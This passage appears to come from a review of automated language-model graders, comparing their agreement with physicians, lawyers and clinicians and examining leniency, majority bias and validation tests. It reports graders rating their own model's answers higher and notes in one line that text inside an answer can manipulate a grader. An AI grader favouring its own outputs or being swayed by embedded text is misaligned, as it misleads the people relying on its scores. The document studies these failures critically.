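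It's hard to say why the criminal law figure is lower. Students wrote those solutions at home over several months, and the solutions average about 6,600 words, compared with 1,500 for the public law scripts. The public law instructor also wrote the grading scheme and graded the scripts, so a model that followed the scheme was applying the standard used for the grades. For criminal law, a legal expert wrote the scheme for this study from the instructor's guidance, after research assistants had graded the solutions without it, so the model may have applied different weights from the assistants. Nobody measured how closely the assistants agreed with one another, so 0.60 could be well below human agreement or close to it.

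### Medicine

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' marks. A grader that passed criteria at random, at the physicians' rate of 77%, would score about 0.50. If a grader and the physicians pass the same share of criteria,

macro F1 = (1 + κ) / 2,

so 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. If they pass different shares, macro F1 is lower than this formula gives. The conversion is rough, but it puts the grader close to the physicians' own chance-corrected agreement, calculated earlier as 0.38. Borgohain and Mariathas likewise report that the grader's agreement with physicians and the physicians' agreement with each other both ranged from 55% to 75%. GPT-4.1 is therefore about as good as another physician at predicting a physician's mark, but neither is very good at it.

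In *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, 20 clinicians and a panel of models rated answers from two open-ended datasets on the same three scales. The panel's intraclass correlation with the clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' correlation with one another was 0.43. The clinicians faced a harder test, because the researchers compared them one pair at a time but compared the panel's average with the average of the two or more clinicians who had rated each answer.

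We can estimate how a clinician would have done on the panel's terms. Both ICCs describe the mean of two sets of ratings, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation r between two single clinicians:

r = 0.43 / (2 − 0.43) = 0.27.

If any two clinicians correlate at r, a third clinician should correlate with their average at

r × √(2 / (1 + r)) = 0.27 × √(2 / 1.27) = 0.34.

Converting this back to an ICC for two sets of ratings gives

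2 × 0.34 / (1 + 0.34) = 0.51,

which is slightly above the panel's 0.47. The estimate assumes that all clinicians are equally reliable and that each answer had two of them. It doesn't prove that the panel is worse than a clinician, but the order of the published figures could easily reverse in a fair comparison.

Graders do better on narrower questions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) asked ten language models whether AI-written clinical summaries contained particular facts. The models' combined verdict had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority vote of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The 95% intervals overlap widely (0.66 to 0.92 and 0.49 to 0.83), so the study supports the paper's claim that the panel is no worse than one physician but gives little support for saying it is better.

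The highest agreement comes from an even simpler question. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, simulated emergency patients who press an AI doctor for a CT scan, antibiotics or opioids that they don't need. Three language models read each conversation and chose one of four labels: the doctor gave in, refused appropriately, refused badly or avoided the request. The majority decided. Two physicians independently labeled 95 of the conversations, with these kappas:

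| Label | Panel and physician A | Panel and physician B | The two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in | 0.957 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Refused appropriately | 0.874 | 0.771 | 0.895 |

For "gave in", these kappas mean that each pair disagreed on only two or three of the 95 conversations. Anyone who reads the whole conversation can usually tell whether the doctor agreed to order the scan. Deciding whether a refusal was appropriate takes more judgment, and on that question the panel agreed with each physician less closely than the physicians agreed with each other.

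The panel also never used the label for avoiding the request, which one physician gave to five conversations and the other to ten. One of its three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave that label to seven conversations, but the other two outvoted it each time. The panel classified 56% of the conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with the physicians' 49% and 44%, so it probably counted some evasive replies as appropriate refusals. The kappas near 0.95 therefore support using the panel to count how often a model gives in, but not to judge how well it refuses.

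### Law

Legal studies report human agreement less consistently. The table includes one new study, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025), which turned Korean court judgments into lists of legal issues. Language models predicted how the court would rule, and lawyers and automated graders checked whether each prediction raised the right issues and decided them as the court had.

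| Study | What the grader was compared with | Grader and experts | Between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, PRBench | Each of two experts | κ 0.603 | κ 0.589 |
| Drozdov and colleagues, Legal Research Bench | Majority of three attorneys | κ 0.715 | κ 0.644 |
| Chen and colleagues, LexRubric | Each of three experts | κ 0.589 | Not reported |
| Nagl and colleagues, BenGER | Mean of three reviewers | Correlation 0.76 | ICC 0.63 |
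| Lee and colleagues, Korean judgments | Lawyers | α 0.62 to 0.74 | α 0.87 |

PRBench has the fairest comparison. Akyürek and colleagues compared each grader with each of the two experts separately, averaged the results, and compared the experts with each other in the same way. The figure in the table is for o4-mini, which they chose for its low cost. GPT-4.1 reached 0.605 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. The results combine law and finance, so they don't show how closely the graders matched experts on legal answers alone.

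PRBench's experts have a higher macro F1 than o4-mini, 0.813 against 0.801. But the experts' macro F1 is inconsistent with their kappa of 0.589, which by the formula above allows a macro F1 of at most 0.795. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different sets of marks. o4-mini is slightly ahead of the experts if the kappa is right, and slightly behind if the macro F1 is right, since the experts' kappa must then be at least 0.626. The difference is small in both cases, so it is reasonable to conclude that o4-mini agrees with an expert about as closely as another expert does.

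LexRubric doesn't support such a conclusion because it gives no figure for how often experts agree with each other. Its grader and the experts gave the same verdict on 79% of criteria. The experts earned about $1.50 per question, and each question required about 114 verdicts (six answers, each judged on an average of 19 criteria). They may not have had much time for each verdict, so some of the disagreement could be due to their carelessness.

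LexRubric's grader does better at ranking models, because errors on single criteria partly cancel out. It agreed with the experts on the order of 90% of the 15 possible pairs among the six models. Its rankings matched those of three other automated graders on about 99% of pairs, but that comparison covered 18 models with scores from 6% to 75%, which are much easier to order than six mostly strong models.

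The Korean study shows most clearly that automated graders can fall short of experts. Two groups of lawyers who graded answers to 44 cases reached an alpha of 0.87, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT and Gemini models and only 0.20 for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The models tended to be too lenient, often accepting a legal concept that only resembled the correct one. Half of the score depends on whether the answer predicted the court's order, which is easy to check, so agreement on the legal issues alone may be lower for both lawyers and models.

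The lawyers probably agreed so closely because the court had already decided every issue, and they only had to compare the answer with its ruling. Their close agreement was hard for the graders to match. On PRBench, where experts agree much less, a grader can match human agreement with a kappa of only 0.6. So a grader that "performs at human level" may still make many mistakes on a task where experts disagree.

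### Why "above human level" can mislead

On Legal Research Bench, all three candidate graders had higher agreement figures than the attorneys. Three attorneys and the graders marked 341 criteria in 45 answers. GPT-5.4, which became the benchmark's grader, matched the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of the criteria; Drozdov and colleagues report a human baseline of 83.4%.

In the text, that baseline is how often attorneys agree with the majority, but in the table it is how often two attorneys agree with each other. The table is more likely to be right, because its caption gives the comparison between attorneys as the reason for omitting human rates of wrong passes and wrong fails.

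If two attorneys agree on 83.4% of criteria, we can work out how often each one agrees with the majority. When three attorneys mark a criterion, either all of them agree or one dissents. A dissent makes two of the three pairs disagree, so with s for the share of criteria that have a dissent,

1 − (2/3)s = 0.834,

which gives s = 0.249. Each attorney is the dissenter in a third of those cases on average, and therefore matches the majority on

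1 − 0.249 / 3 = 0.917.

By this measure, the attorneys score 91.7% and GPT-5.4 scores 87.4%. But this comparison is also unfair, because each attorney's own vote helps decide the majority. A fair test would compare a fourth attorney's marks on the same criteria with the majority of the first three.

Nobody ran that test, but we can estimate how a fourth attorney similar to the other three would do. If attorneys are as likely to make a mistake on one criterion as on another, the fourth would match the majority of the other three on 89.0% of criteria. If they always agree on about two-thirds of the criteria and in effect toss a coin on the rest, the fourth would match the majority on only 83.4%, because the majority of three coin tosses is no easier to predict than a single toss. The true figure is probably between the two.

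| Comparison on Legal Research Bench | Criteria with the same mark |
|---|---|
| Two attorneys | 83.4% |
| A fourth attorney and the majority (estimate) | 83.4% to 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 and the majority | 87.4% |
| Each attorney and a majority that includes their own vote | 91.7% |

GPT-5.4 falls within the range for a fourth attorney, so it could be slightly better or slightly worse at grading than an attorney. Drozdov and colleagues could narrow this down without new grading by reporting how often GPT-5.4 matched each attorney separately, as Akyürek and colleagues did for PRBench.

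BenGER also compares its grader with an average and its human reviewers with one another. For PLawBench, the Chinese benchmark, Nagl reports a correlation of 0.72 to 0.86 for the grader, depending on the task, and 0.84 to 0.88 for the human experts. This comparison favors the humans, because each expert is compared with the experts' mean, which probably includes that expert's own grade. LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, is the only legal benchmark in Nagl's survey that avoids such unequal comparisons. It uses a procedure called the alternative annotator test, which its grader passed.

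### From single criteria to whole answers

Legal Research Bench uses all-pass grading, so even a fairly accurate grader can do a lot of damage. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 7.0% of all criteria and wrongly passed 5.6%. According to the attorneys' majority, 67.7% of the criteria were met, so the grader wrongly failed about one in ten of those (7.0 / 67.7 = 10.3%). The median question has nine criteria. If the grader's errors were independent, an answer that met all nine would pass only

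(1 − 0.103)⁹ = 0.37

of the time, and the benchmark would mark almost two-thirds of fully correct answers as wrong.

Wrongly passing a criterion matters less than wrongly failing one, because an answer that misses three criteria passes only if the grader overlooks all three. This is why Drozdov and colleagues didn't choose the grader with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.726). It wrongly failed about 14% of the met criteria. If those errors were independent, only about a quarter of fully correct answers would pass when graded on nine criteria.

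GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 39 of 45 whole answers (86.7%), more than would be expected if its errors on individual criteria were independent. The reported kappa of 0.710 for whole answers implies that about 16 of the 45 were fully correct. The answers had 7.6 criteria on average, fewer than the benchmark as a whole. With independent errors, the grader would have wrongly failed about nine of the 16, but it disagreed with the majority on only six answers in total, counting errors in both directions.

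The errors therefore seem to cluster, with several in some answers and none in many others. For example, an answer might organize its argument in a way the rubric's author didn't expect, causing the grader to miss several points the answer makes. Under all-pass grading, clustering means fewer answers wrongly fail, since one wrongly failed criterion has the same effect on an answer's result as three. But 45 answers are too few to be confident about the pattern.

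The grader's apparent lead over the attorneys disappears when whole answers are compared. Two attorneys agreed on 87.9% of them, slightly more than the grader's 86.7%, even though the grader was still compared with the majority.

Long rubrics remain a concern because they give the grader more chances to fail a correct answer. Across the 13 models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, 41.8% of answers passed on questions with six or fewer criteria, but only 15.2% on questions with 13 or more. Longer rubrics probably belong to harder questions, and a model has more chances to leave something out, but grading errors may also explain part of the drop. Attorneys could check this by regrading a sample of answers that failed on only one criterion.

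### Mental health

SIM-VAIL's automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the doctors who checked it rated how concerning a chatbot's replies were on a scale from 1 to 10. The grader's ratings correlated with a single doctor's at 0.49, and two doctors' ratings of the same replies correlated at 0.41. These figures are directly comparable because each compares one rater with one doctor. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings are at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment.

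That conclusion is plausible but not firmly established. The correlation between doctors comes from the 104 replies that had at least two ratings, which gives it a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.56. The researchers also chose replies spread across all ten of the grader's score levels. Including more replies with extreme grader scores tends to raise the grader's correlation with the doctors more than the doctors' correlation with each other. On an ordinary mix of replies, the grader's lead might be smaller or disappear.

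It is also easy to beat one doctor when doctors agree so little. By the formula used for MedHELM, the average of two doctors should correlate with a third at

0.41 × √(2 / 1.41) = 0.49,

the same as the grader. The average of a very large number of doctors would reach √0.41, or 0.64. On these figures, the grader does about as well as two doctors together and clearly worse than a large panel. A panel of psychiatrists might also agree more closely with one another and set a higher bar.

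These correlations don't measure whether the grader is as strict as the doctors, because the researchers first subtracted each doctor's average rating. The correlations would be the same if the grader scored every reply three points higher than the doctors did. In that case, a developer could use the grader to rank replies from safer to more worrying, but not to apply a fixed cutoff, such as blocking any reply that scores 7 or higher.

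The study's other human check looks stronger. The lead researcher's ratings of whole conversations had an ICC of 0.73 with those of another grader, Claude Opus 4.5. A whole conversation gives a rater more information than a single exchange. But the researcher had also helped select the risks the grader checks for, so the two were more likely to agree.

The two human checks covered only overall concern, one of the 13 mental health measures. For the other 12, such as whether a reply encourages dependence on the chatbot, the evidence comes from models. In one test, a model wrote replies that were intentionally good or bad on each measure, and the grader nearly always told them apart. Real chatbot replies are seldom so clear-cut, so the test shows that the grader can recognize obvious problems, but not that it would agree with clinicians about subtle ones.

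VERA-MH's grader also has a higher agreement figure than the clinicians (an alpha of 0.81 against 0.77), but the two figures are measured against unequal references, as in Legal Research Bench. A larger panel, like CounselBench's 100 mental health professionals, could give a more precise human figure and show how much it depends on a few individuals.

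## Systematic errors of automated graders

An automated grader can agree with experts on most answers and still err in the same direction almost every time it disagrees with them. Suppose clinicians pass 60 of 100 chatbot replies, and two automated graders each agree with the clinicians on 80. One grader wrongly passes 10 replies and wrongly fails 10, so it reports the correct pass rate of 60%. The other wrongly passes 20 and wrongly fails none, so it reports 80% and passes half of the 40 replies the clinicians failed. The two graders have nearly the same kappa, 0.58 and 0.55.

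Random errors cancel out as the number of replies grows, but errors in one direction don't. These errors do the least harm when they are equally large for every model, because the ranking of the models then stays the same, though their size often differs between models. Nagl reports that text inside an answer can also manipulate a grader, and such manipulation will normally raise the score.

### Leniency

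In Afrasyab's study, four language models and two independent clinicians graded the same 50 replies to medical questions with missing information. One clinician passed 52% of the replies as handling the gap appropriately, and the other passed 70%. In the last two columns, the first number counts replies the model passed and the clinician failed, and the second counts the reverse.

| Grader | Replies passed | Against the stricter clinician | Against the more lenient clinician |
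|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 17 and 1 | 9 and 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 16 and 2 | 8 and 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 and 2 | 8 and 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 9 and 2 | 5 and 7 |

All four models were too lenient by the stricter clinician's standard. By the other clinician's standard, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient, while Gemini and Grok were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. The kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47, and Afrasyab suggests that they may follow different policies. One may want a chatbot to ask questions before giving advice, while the other may accept conditional advice that admits uncertainty. How lenient the models were therefore depends partly on which policy is right.

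The choice of grader affects how safe the models appear. The rates of overconfident replies mentioned earlier, 6% to 28%, come from a first run graded only by GPT-5.5, the most lenient of the four graders. Afrasyab relies mainly on later estimates that use all four. Of the 50 replies that the two clinicians also graded, GPT-5.5 marked 16% as overconfident, while the clinicians marked 30% and 48%. Afrasyab wrote the paper alone, funded it through his own company and served as a third rater, but the comparison with the two clinicians doesn't depend on his ratings.

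Afrasyab also tried stricter ways of combining the four models. When a reply had to pass all four, the panel passed 8 of the replies that the stricter clinician failed, down from 17 for GPT-5.5 alone, and kappa with that clinician rose from 0.26 to 0.56. But the panel failed 9 replies that the more lenient clinician passed, up from 2, and kappa with that clinician stayed about the same (0.38 against 0.40). Requiring unanimity seems to raise the pass mark rather than improve judgment. Grok alone did almost as well against the stricter clinician, with a kappa of 0.55. These results are exploratory and come from trying eight grading rules on 50 replies.

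A task-specific rubric might help more, because it would leave the grader less room for leniency and its author would have to settle the clinicians' policy dispute in advance. Nobody has tested this on Afrasyab's replies.

Giving the grader official criteria and a correct solution doesn't guarantee strictness, however. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on the exam's practical case. To pass, a candidate needs 50 of 100 points and no cardinal error, which is serious enough to fail the judgment by itself. The official committee failed all three. GPT-4o then graded the same judgments, using the criteria and the correct legal analysis. Each table cell shows the committee's points followed by GPT-4o's.

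| Judgment written by | Use of legal provisions | Analysis of the facts | Language and style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0, 28 | 5, 27 | 7, 8 | 37, 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0, 28 | 8, 27 | 7, 8 | 30, 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 0, 28 | 4, 25 | 3, 8 | 8, 85 |

GPT-4o's grades for language were close to the committee's, but it missed almost all the legal errors. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist and a legal problem that GPT-4.1 had invented. GPT-4o's grades were 51 to 77 points higher than the committee's, with the largest gap for the worst judgment, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct them. The grades are also unreliable for ranking. GPT-4o put Claude's judgment first instead of GPT-4.1's, and its grades spanned only 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's.

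This test is small, with three judgments on one case, and its grader is now old. The committee knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made it harsher, but that can't explain the nonexistent articles.

A rule that fails any judgment with a listed fatal error might have caught these three, but Nagl notes that nobody has tested this. Such a rule would probably work best for errors that software can check, such as citing an article that doesn't exist. Noticing that a real article doesn't apply takes the same legal knowledge that GPT-4o seemed to lack.

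Automated graders can be too strict as well as too lenient. On Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.4 wrongly failed slightly more criteria than it wrongly passed, and the grader for ClinConsensus was stricter than physicians. Developers therefore have to count their own grader's wrong passes and wrong fails to see which are more common.

### Preference for a model's own answers

In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own replies, while the other three models passed 70% of them on average. About 5 points of that 16-point gap reflect general leniency, since GPT-5.5 was also that much more lenient than the others toward replies from other models. The remaining 11 or so points could be chance. The evidence for self-preference is stronger across all four models together. Of the 24 possible ways to pair the four graders with the four models, pairing each grader with its own replies showed the strongest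 preference, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

A preference of this size can change a ranking. GPT-5.5 graded 14% of its own replies as overconfident, which placed it second of the four models, but the other three models graded 30% of them as overconfident, which placed it third.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* reports similar gaps on a much larger scale. Five models answered 3,800 questions in the style of German medical exams, and nine models, including those five, graded the answers using a reference answer. Four of the five rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than graders from other model families did. The fifth, a small Qwen model, rated its own about 4 points lower. The study didn't subtract each grader's general leniency, so the models' true preference for their own answers may be smaller,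 as it was for GPT-5.5.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The answers came from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and each physician judged questions from their own specialty. OpenEvidence ranked first and GPT-5.5 last on all five criteria, which were accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, ease of verification and completeness.

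The three general-purpose models then compared the same pairs, without knowing which system had written which answer and without a rubric or reference answer. The study measured how well each grader's ranking matched the physicians' with Kendall's tau, averaged over the five qualities. Four systems form six pairs on each quality, or 30 pairs in total. If there were no ties,

tau = (pairs in the physicians' order − pairs in the reverse order) / 30.

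| Grader | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three models as a panel | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

A random ranking would get 15 pairs right on average. The study concludes that the graders generally agreed with the physicians about the best system. But putting OpenEvidence first on all five qualities would by itself get 15 pairs right, so GPT-5.5 and the panel must each have put another system first at least once. GPT-5.5 favored itself most on accuracy and clinical utility.

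The panel did worse than two of its three members. The models' win rates were more lopsided than the physicians'. A grader with very lopsided results has a large influence on an average, so GPT-5.5 may have pulled the panel's results toward its own.

The correlations are rough because the physicians rated some of the systems almost equally. Claude and Gemini, for example, were less than one percentage point apart on accuracy. GPT-5.5's last place is much more certain, but its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and length affected the physicians' ratings too. GPT-5.5 may simply rate concise answers higher, including its own. Afrasyab can't separate a preference for the grader's own provider from a preference for a familiar style either.

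The study's authors work at universities and hospitals and have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it invited completed the evaluation. The company's role and the low response rate are reasons for caution about OpenEvidence's first place, but they have less bearing on whether GPT-5.5 favors itself.

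The usual remedy for self-preference is a grader from another provider. Afrasyab's results show that this can change the ranking, but they don't show that it brings the grades closer to clinicians' judgments. When each model's own provider was excluded, a majority of the remaining graders still passed 12 replies that the stricter clinician failed, the same number as when the full panel needed three votes out of four. Excluding a different grader for each model also means that the models face graders of different strictness. A grader from a company with no model in the comparison would avoid this problem. Pombal and colleagues, cited by Afrasyab, found self-preference even when the criteria were objective, which suggests that a detailed rubric isn't enough to prevent it.

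### Siding with the majority

On the three disputed Thai bar answers, which left out the decisive section of the statute, two examiners gave 6 to 8 points and the third gave 1 or 2. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, 26 language models graded the same answers using the same regulation and model solution, and none reproduced the strict examiner's grading. Twenty-two scored in or near the majority's range, and three scored between the two ranges. The remaining model, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.33 points, close to the strict examiner's scores, but didn't stay within that examiner's range.

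The models came from many companies and varied widely in size and price, so switching to a different or larger one is unlikely to help. Eight of them had also taken the exam, and those that scored lower on it followed the majority more closely when grading than those that scored higher.

The majority may have the better reading, but the regulation doesn't settle the point, and three examiners are too few to show which reading most Thai examiners hold. The evidence comes from one kind of omission in three answers to one question, so it is a clear example but doesn't show how often this happens.

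Choosing a grader by its agreement with experts makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer compares several models' grades with those of the examiners' majority. A model that grades like the strict examiner gets all three disputed answers "wrong", so the developer rejects it for one that grades like the other two. The chosen grader then applies the majority's reading to every future answer, and its high agreement figure doesn't show that a qualified examiner would have failed some of them.

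A clear rule on missing citations would probably bring models' grades closer to examiners', but nobody has tested one. Until examiners agree on a rule, a benchmark could report scores under both readings.

### Grading every answer

A physician who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer can decline to grade it. In the German clinical study, both physicians and models could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers overall. Those seven include the two that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, which graded all 19,000 answers.

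Some of this difference is reasonable. The questions covered medicine broadly, but most of the ten physicians work in neurology departments. They therefore had good reason to skip questions from other fields. A language model's knowledge is spread more evenly across specialties.

Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of the answers in the study's 200-question core set, and it marked none of them as doubtful. Its kappa of 0.694 is close to the 0.709 for a physician compared with the other nine, but the calculation leaves out abstentions, so it doesn't show whether a grader flags doubtful answers. Developers can't use this grader to find the doubtful cases that physicians should check.

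Giving models the option to abstain wasn't enough, and more abstentions wouldn't necessarily be better. The two smallest models abstained most often, on 4% and 6% of answers, but agreed least with the physicians, and one of them abstained more on easy questions than on hard ones. A useful grader would abstain on the answers it is likely to grade incorrectly, but the study didn't test whether any model could do this.

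Disagreement between several graders could serve as a partial warning instead. In Afrasyab's data, the four models disagreed on 13 of the 50 replies. If a clinician graded those 13 and the models' unanimous verdicts stood for the other 37, the models would still pass 8 of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician failed as overconfident.

### Graders that agree with one another

Several graders can agree because they all recognize a good answer, or because they share a bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared these explanations using 1,182 answers to everyday questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. Five language models and three people scored each answer, and the researchers calculated the average correlation between pairs of raters. The human raters weren't licensed professionals, so the correlations may differ for physicians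 or lawyers.

If the models and the humans measured the same quality and made independent errors, the correlation between a model and a human would be about

√(correlation between models × correlation between humans).

| Criterion | Between models | Between humans | Model and human, expected | Model and human, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
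| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.356 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.501 | 0.418 |

On acceptable language, the models' ratings agree with one another as closely as the humans' do, but a model and a human agree much less. The correlation between a model and a human is 0.207, or 58% of the 0.356 expected from the agreement within each group. By the same formula, the average of a very large number of models would correlate with the average of a very large number of humans at only about 0.58, because averaging removes the models' individual errors but not the differences from human ratings that they share.

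The gap was wider when models and humans chose the better of two answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Kappa was 0.445 between models but only 0.128 between models and humans. After training on human ratings, three open models used more of the scale, but their correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

The observed correlation was closer to the expected one when the criteria were checkable. It reached 83% of the expected correlation on the task's requirements, with the same answers, models and raters. This supports writing criteria that a grader can check, although that may not be possible for qualities such as warmth or persuasiveness.

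The German study also found little benefit from adding graders. It tested 64 combinations of seven models, and the best, a panel of five, had a kappa only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone. That gain may be luck, because the researchers chose and tested the panel on the same questions.

Agreement between graders can still help weed out unsuitable ones. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used it to choose models to grade an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They kept a model if it agreed with two commercial models about as well as those two agreed with each other. They found no sign that any grader favored its own model family. However, no dental hygiene expert has graded the coach's responses yet, and the researchers acknowledge that graders can agree and still be wrong.

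One of the two commercial models also reported hallucinations that no other grader found. A rule based on agreement counts this against the model, but the errors it reported may be real. An expert would have to read those responses to find out.

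## Deciding when an automated grader can replace an expert

A developer deciding whether to stop paying experts needs a fair test of the automated grader and a way to correct its remaining errors, not just a kappa. How strict both must be depends on what the scores are for.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It checks whether the grader represents a group of experts at least as well as one of the group's own members does. At least three experts and the grader mark the same 50 to 100 answers. The test then works as follows:

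1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each answer, check whether the grader or that expert is closer to the remaining experts.
3. Calculate the share of answers on which the grader is at least as close, and the share on which the expert is. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a margin from the expert's share, because the grader costs less, and test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the result.
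5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose three lawyers give a memo 4, 7 and 8 points out of 10, and the grader gives it 7. The lawyers who gave 7 and 8 average 7.5. The grader is 0.5 points from that average, while the lawyer who gave 4 is 3.5 points away. If we compare each of the other lawyers with the average of the remaining two, the grader is closer than the lawyer who gave 8 and ties with the one who gave 7.

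The alternative annotator test compares the grader and the left-out expert with the same people, so it avoids the unequal comparisons in many of the studies above. It also requires evidence that the grader is good enough, so a small sample makes the test harder to pass. DeShong and colleagues instead propose keeping a grader if its agreement with experts is "not distinguishable" from the experts' agreement with one another, a standard that almost any grader meets when there are few answers.

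The margin has a large effect on whether a grader passes. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their experiments, almost every model passed when the margin was above 0.3 and failed when it was below 0.05. With a margin of 0.2 and a few hundred answers, a grader can pass even if the expert is closer on 55% of answers and the grader on only 45%.

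A margin of 0.2 is too generous when bad replies are rare. Suppose three clinicians all fail the same 10 of 100 replies, and a grader passes all 100 without reading them. The grader does at least as well as each clinician on 90% of the replies, and each clinician does at least as well as the grader on 100%. The gap of 0.10 is within the margin, so the grader passes the test despite missing every bad reply. Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in ratings of news summaries, where people gave 89% of the summaries the top mark for consistency. The only model that passed on consistency was a small one that also gave mostly top marks. They suggest giving rare grades more weight.

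They also recommend testing each quality separately. In one of their datasets, four experts had rated chatbots' emotional support for queer young people on ten qualities. GPT-4o won against three of the four experts overall. But on four of the ten qualities, all six models tested failed, often because the quality required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. The models are old now, but a good overall result could hide the same weakness in a newer one.

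### What LEXam's result proves

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is the main legal example. It is a benchmark drawn from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, and its automated grader gives each answer the lowest of the scores from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. Three experts with Swiss master's degrees in law, who had finished or were working on doctorates, scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. When each expert was left out in turn, the grader's scores were closer than that expert's to the other two experts' scores on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. With the margin set to zero, the grader beat all three experts.

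It's unclear how much this proves, because the experts' weighted kappa was only 0.49. Their scores correlated at 0.70, so they probably ranked the answers fairly similarly but differed in how strict they were. When experts differ in this way, a grader of average strictness has an advantage in matching their scores. If three experts give an answer 3, 5 and 7, a grader that gives it 5 is closer to the other two experts' scores than the strict or lenient expert is, and just as close as the middle expert is.

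Fan and colleagues checked whether a grader could pass the test by giving every answer the same score. In 50.7% of comparisons, a constant score of 3 or 4 was at least as close to the other experts' scores as the left-out expert's score was, so these experts were easy to match. But no constant score passed the test, and the real grader was closer in 71.3% of comparisons, so it did more than give safe middle scores.

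Passing therefore shows that the grader could replace one expert on this panel without moving the scores further from those of the other two, but not that the scores are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal grader under their test always gives the majority's mark, or the experts' mean on a points scale, so a grader can't do better on the test by giving a sound minority reading. Nagl recommends accepting a set of grades where several are defensible, and cites a study in which graders performed up to 31% worse when they were chosen by comparison with labels that forced raters to pick a single answer.

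LEXam's result probably makes its automated grader look somewhat better than it is. Fan and colleagues tried 12 models and combinations on the same 50 answers and chose the cheapest combination that beat all three experts. That combination is likely to do a little worse on new answers. The experts were also co-authors and had read the grader's instructions. But experts could never have graded the whole benchmark. The 50 answers took each of them about 10 hours, or 12 minutes per answer. At that pace, grading 35 models on 2,541 questions would take one person about 17,800 hours, roughly ten years of full-time work.

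A pass applies only to the grader tested. Without GPT-4o, the other two models beat none of the experts with a margin of zero, though they beat all three with a margin of 0.15. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites LEXam's validated panel to support using three models, but it uses three different ones. LEXam's result shows that a three-model panel can work, but it doesn't validate GPBam's. Even updating the same model can change its grading, and Nagl cites a study in which updates shifted a grader's severity by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000.

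### Panels that change from answer to answer

Many expert studies can't use the original test because different experts grade different answers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual grades instead of individual people. It draws three human grades for each answer, swaps one at random for the automated grader's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random samples of the answers. The grader passes if we can be confident that the swap increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than a tenth.

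This test would suit VERA-MH, whose three raters changed from one conversation to the next. Their alpha was 0.77, so the swap could lower it by at most 0.023. HealthBench doesn't qualify because most of its cases have only two physicians and the test needs three.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, mostly of general tasks like rating restaurant reviews. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. One dataset, of photographs, had known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people on this dataset passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people mostly get the label right, as they did for 94% of these photographs.

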